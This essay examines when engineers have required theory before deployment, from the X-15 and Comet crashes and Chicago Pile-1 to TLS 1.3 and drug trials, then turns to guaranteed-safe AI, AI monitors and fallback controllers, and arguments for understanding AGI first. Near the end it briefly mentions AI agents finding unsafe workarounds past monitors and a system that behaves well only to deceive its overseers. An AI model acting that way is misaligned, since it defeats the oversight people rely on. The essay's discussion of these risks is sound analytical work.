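The engineers prepared carefully. US Air Force studies in 1956 had concluded that a self-adjusting controller was feasible, and test flights in two other types of aircraft followed. They also connected the MH-96 to a full-size working replica of the X-15's controls and flew complete missions on a simulator. But nobody had proved that the controller and the aircraft would stay stable together, and the MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain. By November 1967, it had flown 64 times without a fatal accident. By the rule of three, that record supports only the claim that fewer than about one flight in 21 would end in a fatal accident.

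On 15 November, a minute after Major Michael Adams's X-15 dropped from its carrier aircraft, an experiment in the wing-tip began to arc and disturbed the electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on and the aircraft drifted off its heading, but ground control kept telling Adams he was in good shape. He went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound and came out of it in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

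Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, conclude that these oscillations destroyed the aircraft. They also blame a cockpit display with two easily confused modes, managers who had not required tests of the experiment, and ground controllers who could probably have saved the flight by aborting it. Adams could probably have prevented the oscillations by switching the MH-96 off, as he was supposed to do when he took manual control. A theory of stability would have dealt with only one of these causes, the oscillations that broke the aircraft.

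### The stability theory that followed

Control theorists were already working on the missing proof. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes the MIT rule of 1958, an early method for self-adjusting controllers that used a form of gradient descent on the error. The rule could make a system unstable, especially if the adjustments lagged behind the errors. From the mid-1960s, researchers instead used a method devised by the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, in which the designer looks for an energy-like quantity that can never increase.

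In a simple case, let e be the gap between the actual and desired motion, and z the gap between the controller's setting and the correct setting, which nobody knows. Suppose that

de/dt = −e + zφ,

where φ is a signal that the controller can measure. Define V = ½e² + z²/(2γ), where γ sets the speed of adjustment. If the controller changes its setting at the rate

dz/dt = −γeφ,

then

dV/dt = e(−e + zφ) − zeφ = −e².

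V can't grow, so neither gap can exceed a limit set by the starting conditions. The rule uses only e and φ, so the controller doesn't need the correct setting as an input.

This guarantee assumes that the model has the right form and that the system faces no outside disturbances. In 1982 Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that such controllers could fail when those assumptions didn't hold, and theorists spent much of the decade making them more robust. A usable theory arrived about 20 years after the MH-96 first flew on the X-15.

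In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the fatal flight with a reconstruction of the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted, spun and dived much as the real one had. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern controller that had a stability proof, the simulated aircraft completed the flight. They published a longer article on the accident, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, in 2010.

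Their 2008 paper also claims that with modern controllers every one of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe, much more than the simulation can show. They had no recorded data from the crash, chose the 80 per cent figure themselves, and designed the new controller to cope with this kind of failure. The new controller also used more measurements than the MH-96 and had a better fixed part, so the improvement may not have come mainly from the theory. A better controller also would not have corrected the false readings Adams saw.

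NASA reexamined the crash because its Space Launch System rocket uses ideas from the X-15's controller. The resulting review, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), calls it the only crash to have killed the crew of an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. One death in several decades is a good record, but most of those decades came after the stability theory was developed.

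### The Comet and metal fatigue

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. It flew so high that its cabin needed far more pressure than the thin air outside, so the metal stretched slightly on every flight and relaxed on the way down. Repeated loads can crack metal that would easily bear any one of them, which engineers call fatigue. August Wöhler, a German railway engineer, had measured it in axles almost a century earlier. His work led to an empirical law,

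N = A/Sᵐ,

where N is the number of loads the metal survives, S is the stress, and A and m are constants for the material. If m is 5, raising the stress by half shortens the metal's life by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6.

De Havilland's engineers knew about fatigue, but they believed that a cabin strong enough to take twice its working pressure would not fail from fatigue in service. A test section survived more than 16,000 simulated flights. However, the engineers had previously loaded that section to about twice its working pressure, which had never been done to the Comets that carried passengers. The overload permanently stretched the metal around the window corners, leaving it compressed when the pressure was released, and this compression slowed the growth of cracks.

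Two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in the air in January and April 1954, killing 56 people. After the first crash, the airline stopped flying Comets, made dozens of changes to cover every cause anyone could think of, and resumed service. The second crash came 16 days after that. Government investigators then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and pumped the cabin pressure up and down. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including the 1,221 the aircraft had actually flown. The stress at the window corners was about 70 per cent of the metal's breaking strength, far above de Havilland's estimate.

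The Comet is therefore only partly a case of missing theory. The engineers had the empirical law but could not accurately calculate the stress near a window corner, and they did not realise that the overload had made their test specimen unrepresentative. A test on an ordinary Comet would have revealed the problem without any new theory.

### The first nuclear reactor

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field, in a city of more than three million people. They could justify this because they had good reason to think they could control the reactor.

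A uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits, and these can split other nuclei. Let k be the number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the last. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. If L is the average time between generations, the power grows by a factor of about 2.7 every

T = L/(k − 1)

seconds. Most neutrons emerge immediately, and in a pile of graphite and uranium they cause the next fission after about a thousandth of a second. Fermi's team took k up to about 1.0006. With only these prompt neutrons, T would have been 1.7 seconds, and the power would have multiplied about four quadrillion times in a minute. No operator could have managed that by hand.

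But in 1939 researchers in Washington had discovered that fragments of the split nuclei emit a few neutrons late. By modern measurements, these make up about 0.65 per cent of the total and take about 13 seconds on average to appear. This raises the average time between generations to about 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13, or 0.086 seconds. T then comes to more than two minutes, ample time to push in a control rod. The delayed neutrons slow the growth in this way only while k is below about 1.0065, because above that the prompt neutrons can sustain the growth alone.

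Fermi also had evidence from smaller experiments. His group had built about 30 piles that were too small to sustain a reaction. In such a pile, the number of neutrons is proportional to 1/(1 − k), so it is about ten times as high at k = 0.99 as at k = 0.9. As workers added layers to the final pile, the physicists plotted the inverse of the neutron count and extended the line to zero, so they could predict where k would reach 1 before they entered the dangerous region. They also had an emergency rod and men standing by with a neutron-absorbing cadmium solution.

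The theory of 1942 was incomplete. In 1944 a much larger reactor at Hanford in Washington State shut down on its own because xenon, a product of fission, was absorbing its neutrons. This delayed the project but hurt nobody. The theory did cover the failure that could have been catastrophic.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Cant Set The World On Fire* (2023), the physicist Edward Teller suggested the same year that the heat of a fission bomb might make hydrogen in air and water fuse into helium, and that the energy released would spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Nitrogen, the main component of air, was another possible fuel. No small experiment could settle the question, because a small explosion that left the air intact would not show that a larger one would do the same. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire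 with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a reaction usually attributed to Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk.

The reaction could spread only if burning air gained energy faster than it lost it. In the Los Alamos report LA-602, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. Nobody had measured how fast nitrogen fuses, so they assumed about the highest rate that seemed possible. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were 1.6 times gains, and the middle of a fission bomb is roughly a thousand times cooler than that. For bombs big enough to approach that temperature, they identified another source of energy loss.

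This argument needed only an upper limit on the energy gained and a lower limit on the energy lost, not a full theory of burning air. Even so, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote only that a chain reaction was not "likely", and recommended more work because the experimental basis was poor.

LA-602 dates from August 1946, more than a year after the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945. Inside Science describes it as a summary of calculations, and the Los Alamos physicists had satisfied themselves about the risk before the test. Hackaday also seems to date a report by Teller and Konopinski to before the test. In either case, the project's own scientists judged the risk in secret, so nobody outside the project could check their work.

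### An internet protocol with real opponents

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts connections between web browsers and websites. Its designers have to plan for attackers who look for the one case they overlooked. In 2014, for example, researchers showed that an attacker could make a browser fall back to a 1996 predecessor of TLS and recover a login cookie in about 256 attempts per byte.

Paterson and van der Merwe (2016), in *Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS*, contrast two ways of developing the TLS protocol. Up to TLS 1.2, released in 2008, the designers published a version, waited for researchers to break it and patched it. For TLS 1.3, they invited researchers to attack the drafts before release. Van der Merwe's thesis *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* calls this "analysis-prior-to-deployment" and attributes the new version to the many attacks on TLS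 1.2 and pressure to make connections faster.

Cremers, Horvat and colleagues translated several drafts into logical rules for Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks. In their model, the attacker can read, block, alter and replay any message but can't break the encryption itself. People may open any number of connections at once, so ordinary testing could not cover every combination. Tamarin finds a sequence of messages that breaks a security property, proves that none exists within the model, or runs without reaching an answer.

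When researchers added a planned feature to their formal model of draft 10 of TLS 1.3, they found a serious flaw. The feature let a website ask a user to prove their identity after the connection had started. An attacker connected to both sides could pass the user's signature from one connection to the other and impersonate the user. The designers changed what the user signs and published the final standard in August 2018, after 28 drafts.

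The proofs do not cover programming mistakes such as Heartbleed, the 2014 bug that leaked the contents of servers' memory. In 2019, researchers also found a weakness in one less common way of using TLS 1.3. The designers needed field trials too. When browser makers tested drafts on real networks, some network equipment dropped the connections, so the designers made TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2 to that equipment. Trial and error was a sensible way to find this problem because a dropped connection is obvious and does little harm. It is less suited to finding flaws that let attackers read messages, because that harm cannot be undone.

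### Drugs that nobody can explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Since 1962, US law has required proof from controlled studies that a new drug works, but it doesn't require an explanation of how it works.

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the drug and which get a placebo or the usual treatment. The groups then differ only in their treatment and by luck, and statisticians can calculate how much luck could explain. If 100 of 1,000 patients die in one group and 70 of 1,000 in the other, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 1.6 per cent of the time. This calculation doesn't require knowing what the drug does in the body, so medicine relies on a theory of the test instead of a theory of the drug.

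Researchers start drug trials with a few volunteers and low doses, so a bad drug usually harms few people. Trials still miss rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval and sometimes withdraw a drug.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medical AI should meet the same standard. Critics wanted doctors to avoid programs whose answers cannot be explained, even if the alternatives were less accurate. London replied that medicine has never required such explanations, since doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works or how they reached a judgement. He called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because more patients die when diagnoses are less accurate.

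His best evidence is that plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Researchers expected beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped a trial early because more of those taking the supplements developed the disease and died. About half of the drugs that reach the final phase of trials fail there, although their developers usually had a theory of why they should work.

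London also discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra care saved them. Its developers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London answers that the network's predictions were right for patients who received the usual care, including intensive care for those with asthma, and that the mistake would be to use them to decide who needs that care. He would allow opaque programs only for the exact tasks on which researchers have tested them, in trials that compare them with existing practice and measure patients' outcomes.

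But the pneumonia case also supports his opponents' argument, because somebody has to notice that the program is predicting the wrong thing. A trial would probably reveal the mistake, but only after some patients with asthma had gone without intensive care, whereas a readable model can let people find it before anyone is hurt.

Other philosophers have replied that accuracy helps patients only if doctors interpret the results correctly and patients trust them. A less accurate program that doctors understand might save more lives. This prediction is reasonable, but a trial of doctors using each program could test it, which supports London's method. In a 2025 review, Blackman finds the case compelling against opaque programs that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

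The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because a pill contains the same chemical in every hospital, whereas a program's accuracy depends on local patients and records. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed two-thirds of the cases. London's rules would have required tests like this before hospitals relied on the program, but the tests might also have to be repeated at each new site and after each update.

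### Comparing the cases

| Case | Could people undo or limit the harm? | Small-scale trial? | Speed of feedback | Opponent? | Basis for first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-15 controller | No, but limited mainly to the pilot | Yes, but not of every combination of faults | Seconds, too fast to act on | No | Simulation and test flights |
| Comet | No, dozens of deaths per crash | Yes | Slow, after about 1,000 flights | No | Strength calculations and a misleading test |
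| Chicago Pile-1 | No, possibly many people nearby | Yes, in piles too small to run away | Minutes, because of delayed neutrons | No | Theory and small trials |
| Atmospheric ignition | No, and it would affect everyone | No | Too late to help | No | Calculation |
| TLS 1.3 | Engineers can patch the flaw but not recover stolen data | Only for accidental faults | Slow, since theft is often invisible | Yes | Formal analysis and field trials |
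| New drugs | Not for those harmed, but researchers can stop a trial | Yes | Days to years | No | Controlled trials |

Of these features, the two most clearly associated with requiring theory first are the presence of an opponent and the lack of any informative small-scale trial. Irreversible harm is not enough by itself, since medicine runs drug trials even though they can kill people. The extent of the harm matters more. Medicine can learn from trials because a bad drug harms a limited number of people before researchers stop, whereas nobody could have stopped the fire if a nuclear test had ignited the atmosphere.

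Fast feedback is useful only if people have time to respond. People on the ground could see the X-15's controller failing, but the aircraft broke up within 17 seconds. Fermi's operators knew in advance that they would have minutes to respond, because physicists had already discovered delayed neutrons. In that case, theory made a cautious trial possible.

Theory also came first partly because it was available. Within four years of discovering fission, physicists knew enough about neutrons to design a reactor. The designers of the first web-security protocols in the mid-1990s faced opponents too, but they had few practical tools for analysing a whole protocol, and they released the protocols anyway. The six cases here are few and were chosen because they differ so much, so they can't show how far these fields insisted on theory because they needed it and how far because it was available.

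## How far can a proof or a calculation be trusted?

Engineers can insist on having a theory before they build, and the theory can still prove inadequate. Leon Moisseiff, a leading American bridge engineer, relied on a well-established theory when he designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State. The bridge opened in July 1940, and the wind destroyed it four months later.

Engineers had once expected the deck of a suspension bridge to resist uneven loads by its own stiffness. The deflection theory, which Josef Melan published in 1888, added the resistance of the cables, since a load has to work against their tension to push them down. For a load that makes a stretch of length ℓ sag, the resistance is proportional to

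EI(π/ℓ)⁴ + H(π/ℓ)²,

where EI measures the stiffness of the deck and H is the tension in the cables. If ℓ doubles, the deck's resistance falls to a sixteenth but the cables' resistance falls only to a quarter. On a long bridge the cables therefore do most of the work, and a thin deck seems to be enough. Moisseiff extended this reasoning to a steady sideways wind. He gave Tacoma's 2,800-foot main span girders only 8 feet deep, although state engineers had proposed trusses 25 feet deep, which would have cost more.

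The theory was right about steady loads. But air flowing past a thin deck can also feed energy into a deck that is already moving. In a simplified model, the size of a twisting motion changes in proportion to

e^((aV − c)t),

where V is the wind speed, a depends on the shape of the deck, c measures friction and t is time. Twisting dies away if V is below c/a and grows if V is above it. On 7 November, a wind of about 40 miles an hour twisted the deck until it broke, although the bridge could have withstood a much stronger steady push. Practical experience had given some warning. Winds had wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and the Tacoma deck had bounced since before it opened. Engineers were testing models in a wind tunnel when the bridge fell.

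The physicists who designed Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, also left something out. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium, and they had assumed that one of them, lithium-7, would not react. In the explosion, fast neutrons split it and produced more fuel for fusion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) classes this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the underlying physics. The earlier calculation about igniting the atmosphere was less exposed to such a mistake because it assumed roughly the highest possible reaction rate, but it could also have missed a reaction nobody had thought of.

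A mathematical proof can contain an error that goes unnoticed for years. In 2004 the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway published OCB2, a way of encrypting messages that also lets the receiver detect forgeries. He included a proof that OCB2 was secure as long as the cipher inside it was, and it became an international standard in 2009. In 2018, when the proof had been available to specialists for 14 years, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker who obtained the encryption of one suitably chosen message could forge another. Other researchers soon found a way to read secret messages as well. The cipher was sound, but the proof relied on a theorem that restricted how two versions of a component could be used together, and OCB2 broke that restriction when it processed the end of a message.

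### The chance that the argument is flawed

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is only the risk if the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose also that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. Then

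P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Refining the original calculation would hardly help, because the total would still be about one in a million even if the calculated risk were zero.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw may even be generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also divide the ways an argument can fail into three, so that

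P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C),

where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model built from it is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. Tacoma Narrows, like Castle Bravo, was mainly a failure of the model. The mistake in OCB2 was closer to an error of calculation.

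One of their examples is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared it might create a form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists had put this risk below two in a billion per year, partly because natural collisions in space had not destroyed the stars. The physicists' argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, which is far higher than the two-in-a-billion limit it was meant to support.

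In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument that the collider's operators had relied on for five years. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which made the collider look safer.

The formula is hard to apply because it requires P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. A bad argument that something is safe does not make it dangerous, and someone could make almost any activity look reckless by setting this number high enough. Ord and colleagues reply that dropping a pencil, for example, has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it seems just as risky and the two risks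 cancel out. That limits the formula to cases where someone can describe how the disaster would happen, but it does not provide a value for P(X | not A) in those cases.

The formula is more useful as a guide to where effort should go. Adding a second, independent argument helps more than making the first more precise. In the main test case in *Probing the Improbable*, critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva might create black holes. Physicists answered that such holes would evaporate. They added that holes that did not evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. They also showed that if holes could both survive and lose their charge, the fast-growing ones would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws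 are independent, both will fail only one time in a million. But people trained in the same physics may make the same mistakes, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

### What formal verification has achieved

A proof checker such as Lean would catch most mistakes like the one in OCB2. Compilers provide the best test of how much such checking helps. At the French research institute Inria, Xavier Leroy and his colleagues developed CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves what the program does.

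Xuejun Yang and colleagues, who had no stake in the result, tested CompCert and ten other compilers. They ran randomly generated programs through several compilers at a time and checked whether the results differed. By 2011, after three years, they had reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Some were in CompCert, but outside what had been proved. Several of these were in the part that first reads the source program, which had no proof at the time. Others arose because CompCert's description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. After Leroy's team fixed these bugs, about six processor-years of testing found no case in which CompCert produced wrong code. None of the other compilers did as well.

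The seL4 kernel is the core of an operating system and keeps the programs on a computer apart from one another. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of C do what their specification requires. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about two person-years. The proof took 11, and tools that later projects could reuse took another nine. In a later US military project, engineers put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave a team of professional hackers control of one part of its computer. In six weeks, the hackers could not reach the flight controls.

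The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of low-level code worked correctly. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined how such assumptions hold up in practice. They looked for bugs in three verified systems that let groups of computers store data or agree on decisions, and found 16:

| Where the bug lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
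| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. One made a verification tool accept any program if the prover it relied on had crashed. The proofs worked, since the protocols they covered had no bugs, and such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. But users also depend on the unverified parts of the system. Fonseca and colleagues then built a tool to test the unverified parts at the system's edges, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Testing was therefore still worthwhile, and it could be concentrated on what the proofs didn't cover.

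### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems that act in the world. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier has to show that the AI, or each of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model.

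Suppose an AI decides when home batteries charge. The world model would describe how the local power lines respond to any demand within a given range, and the specification might require that no line carries more than its rated current. Before the AI's plan takes effect, the verifier would have to prove that the plan would not overload any line at any demand in that range, which would not require anyone to know why the AI chose it.

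The world model, the specification and the verifier can each be stronger or weaker. World models range from a learned simulator that nobody can inspect to a model derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from a few hand-written limits to a complete account of everything people want. The verifier may prove that a failure is impossible or only that its probability is below some figure. Dalrymple and colleagues do not count ordinary testing as a strong enough verifier, even when extensive and automated.

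They support their case with the history of bridges, reporting that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and that better theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4 per cent a decade. Better materials and inspection probably deserve some of the credit. Even so, the Tacoma Narrows collapse was an exception in a century when theory made bridges much safer.

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is proved safe for n steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

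(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 10,000, this is about 99 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 10,000. A proof that covers a short period can therefore give much more assurance than one that covers a long period, even if neither contains mistakes.

### Can anyone model the world or define harm?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular tool for testing software, likes formal methods but thinks many papers claim too much for them. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. Computers also round the numbers in a network, so a proof that treats them as exact may not apply to the network people run. Dalrymple and colleagues can avoid much of this difficulty by checking the AI's outputs instead of its weights.

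Hatfield-Dodds says that using a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. His example is a machine that makes DNA only after proving that the DNA is safe for humans. He thinks this would require something like a thousand years of progress in biology.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that a model can be useful without being precise. For example, a proof can use a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, as long as the prediction is true. Similarly, a machine that makes DNA could screen out dangerous viruses without simulating a whole human body. It could check whether any of a virus's proteins would help it enter a human cell, and make the DNA only if it found that none would. The defence accepts that this would also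 block some useful gene therapies.

This answer is good in principle, but in the virus example scientists would need reliable upper limits on how strongly proteins interact, including proteins that nobody has made. The rule would also miss toxins, which can kill without infecting a cell. Castle Bravo's designers predicted a range, not a single figure, and the yield was still almost twice the top of that range.

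In case the model is wrong, the proposal adds a monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicted, and a simpler backup controller that takes over if they differ. The AI may act only while the verifier can prove that the backup could still bring the system to safety, so each proof needs to cover only the next few steps. This would suit a power network that can fall back on conventional controls, but it would not help where no safe fallback exists or where the harm is done before the monitor detects a problem.

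Harm is harder to define than an overloaded power line. Dalrymple and colleagues ask how anyone could specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on countless facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler rule, such as a list of forbidden topics, may work until a capable system finds ways to follow it and still do damage. Even according to the defence, the approach does not suit chatbots and has better prospects in areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains.

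This concession matters because the most capable AI models are general-purpose and work largely in ordinary language. Guarantees for grids and software could still limit the damage that such a model, or a person using it, could do, but they would not show that the model itself was safe.

Researchers have begun to test parts of the approach on AI agents, which carry out tasks using software or machines. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system with a formal guarantee of safety for a whole task. In one study, monitoring cut a household agent's unsafe actions by about 65 per cent. In another, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions by agents that handled transactions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to act.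 The review gives most of its main findings the lowest grade for certainty, since each rests on one or two narrow studies. The exact figures may change, but they are a reason to measure safety over whole tasks.

Other assessments of present methods are similar. *Science of Safe AI* concludes that formal verification gives guarantees but works poorly on large systems and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities after a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It distinguishes verification, which checks whether developers built the system right, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system. It also states that the science of trustworthy AI "does not fully cover all risks". The contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and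 several Chinese institutions, so this caution is unlikely to reflect only the views of people who want AI development to slow down.

### Have AI-written proofs lowered the cost?

seL4's proof took 11 person-years, which helps to explain why so little software has one. AI could change this by writing proofs, and people would not have to trust the AI because a proof checker could check its work. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code, short enough for people to examine. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, the best success rate on one set of formal mathematics problems rose from 26 to 63 per cent in a year, and AI systems have since moved on to research-level proofs.

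Language models are much less reliable at writing specifications than at writing proofs. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which language models translated task descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 25 to 34 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. A checker cannot detect this kind of mistake, because a proof can be valid for the wrong specification. AI might help check specifications too, for example by finding surprising cases that a draft would allow, but a person would still have to decide whether those cases were acceptable. AI has therefore probably reduced the work of writing proofs without yet reducing the work of building verified systems by the same amount. A better measure of AI's effect would be the number of person-years that a team now needs to specify and verify a new kernel of seL4's size.

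The British government's research agency ARIA has already changed its plans because of progress in AI. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led, had £59 million to develop AI with quantitative safety guarantees. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams working on applications. One team wanted to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, because grid operators had not adopted a promising AI method that lacked safety guarantees.

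ARIA also planned to choose a single team to develop the programme's machine learning, with a budget of £18 million according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). It cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's leadership said they would probably have chosen nobody, because they now expected ordinary commercial progress to supply many of the capabilities soon. Their forecast concerned the AI that would write models and proofs, and it is not evidence that the resulting guarantees would hold in the physical world.

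ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme has since concentrated on mathematical tools and their use in cybersecurity. Dalrymple has become the programme's technical adviser. Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because software is much easier to describe exactly than a power grid or a human body. But this choice also moves the programme away from the claims that critics doubt most and towards what CompCert and seL4 had already shown to be possible.

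Dalrymple told the Guardian, in remarks that appear in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, that people cannot assume advanced AI systems are reliable, and that the science needed to make them reliable is unlikely to arrive in time because of economic pressure. He thought the next best option was to control the systems and limit the damage they could do.

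## Must advanced AI be understood before it is deployed?

If Dalrymple is right that the science of reliable AI will probably arrive too late, developers can either hold back the most capable systems until someone understands them, or release systems in steps and hope to learn fast enough from what goes wrong. Much of this argument concerns systems nobody has built. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do any cognitive task about as well as a person, and superintelligence means one that far outperforms all people at nearly all such tasks. The main worry is alignment, or making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

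### Understanding first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, is the best-known defender of waiting for theory before deployment. In *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why he wanted theory. He imagines a world with aircraft but no theory of how planets and moons move. Engineers there plan to reach the Moon by pointing a craft at it and letting the pilot steer. A researcher, Beth, objects that nobody can describe any path to the Moon, so the pilot would not know where to steer.

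Beth works on a question that seems irrelevant to the engineers: how fast must a cannonball travel, on a perfectly round Earth without air, to circle the planet and never land? In our world, Newton's physics gives the answer as

v = √(gR),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R the radius of the Earth. This comes to about 7.9 kilometres a second. Nobody plans to reach the Moon by cannon, but people who can't solve this simplified problem have little hope of solving the real one. Beth says she isn't trying to raise a 99 per cent chance of success to 100. She is trying to get past "an approximately 0% chance".

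*An extended rocket alignment analogy* replies that theory was useful for reaching the Moon but far from sufficient, because many of the other problems were at least as hard. Yudkowsky could accept this, since he claims only that theory was necessary. A more serious gap in his dialogue is that missing the Moon means losing only a rocket. American and Soviet engineers lost many early Moon probes and tried again. The dialogue therefore gives a reason to develop a theory at some point, but not to finish it before the first launch.

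MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, whose author speaks only for themselves, supplies the missing premise. With it, the argument for waiting runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake.
2. Nobody knows how to give such a system the right goals.
3. Failures in weaker systems may not show how a superintelligence would fail.
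4. Nobody should therefore build one until someone knows how to do it safely.

There is no direct evidence that the first serious failure would be irreversible. In its reply, MIRI cites the extinction of many large animals over the last 50,000 years, around the time that humans reached their regions. This is good evidence that greater intelligence can be an overwhelming advantage. It is weaker evidence about AI, because people design and test AI systems and decide how much power to give them, while the animals had no such control over humans.

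Commenters on *The Rocket Alignment Problem Part 2* object that nothing in history has had to work perfectly the first time, so past cases cannot support the argument. There is at least one partial exception, the calculation of whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. But that calculation relied on physical limits, and nobody has found similar limits for a superintelligence.

### When trial and error fails

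*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) gives several reasons to doubt that developers can learn enough from earlier steps to succeed at a last step that allows no second try. A system's abilities might jump suddenly, or it might behave well only to deceive its overseers. Wentworth thinks simpler failures are more likely than either of these.

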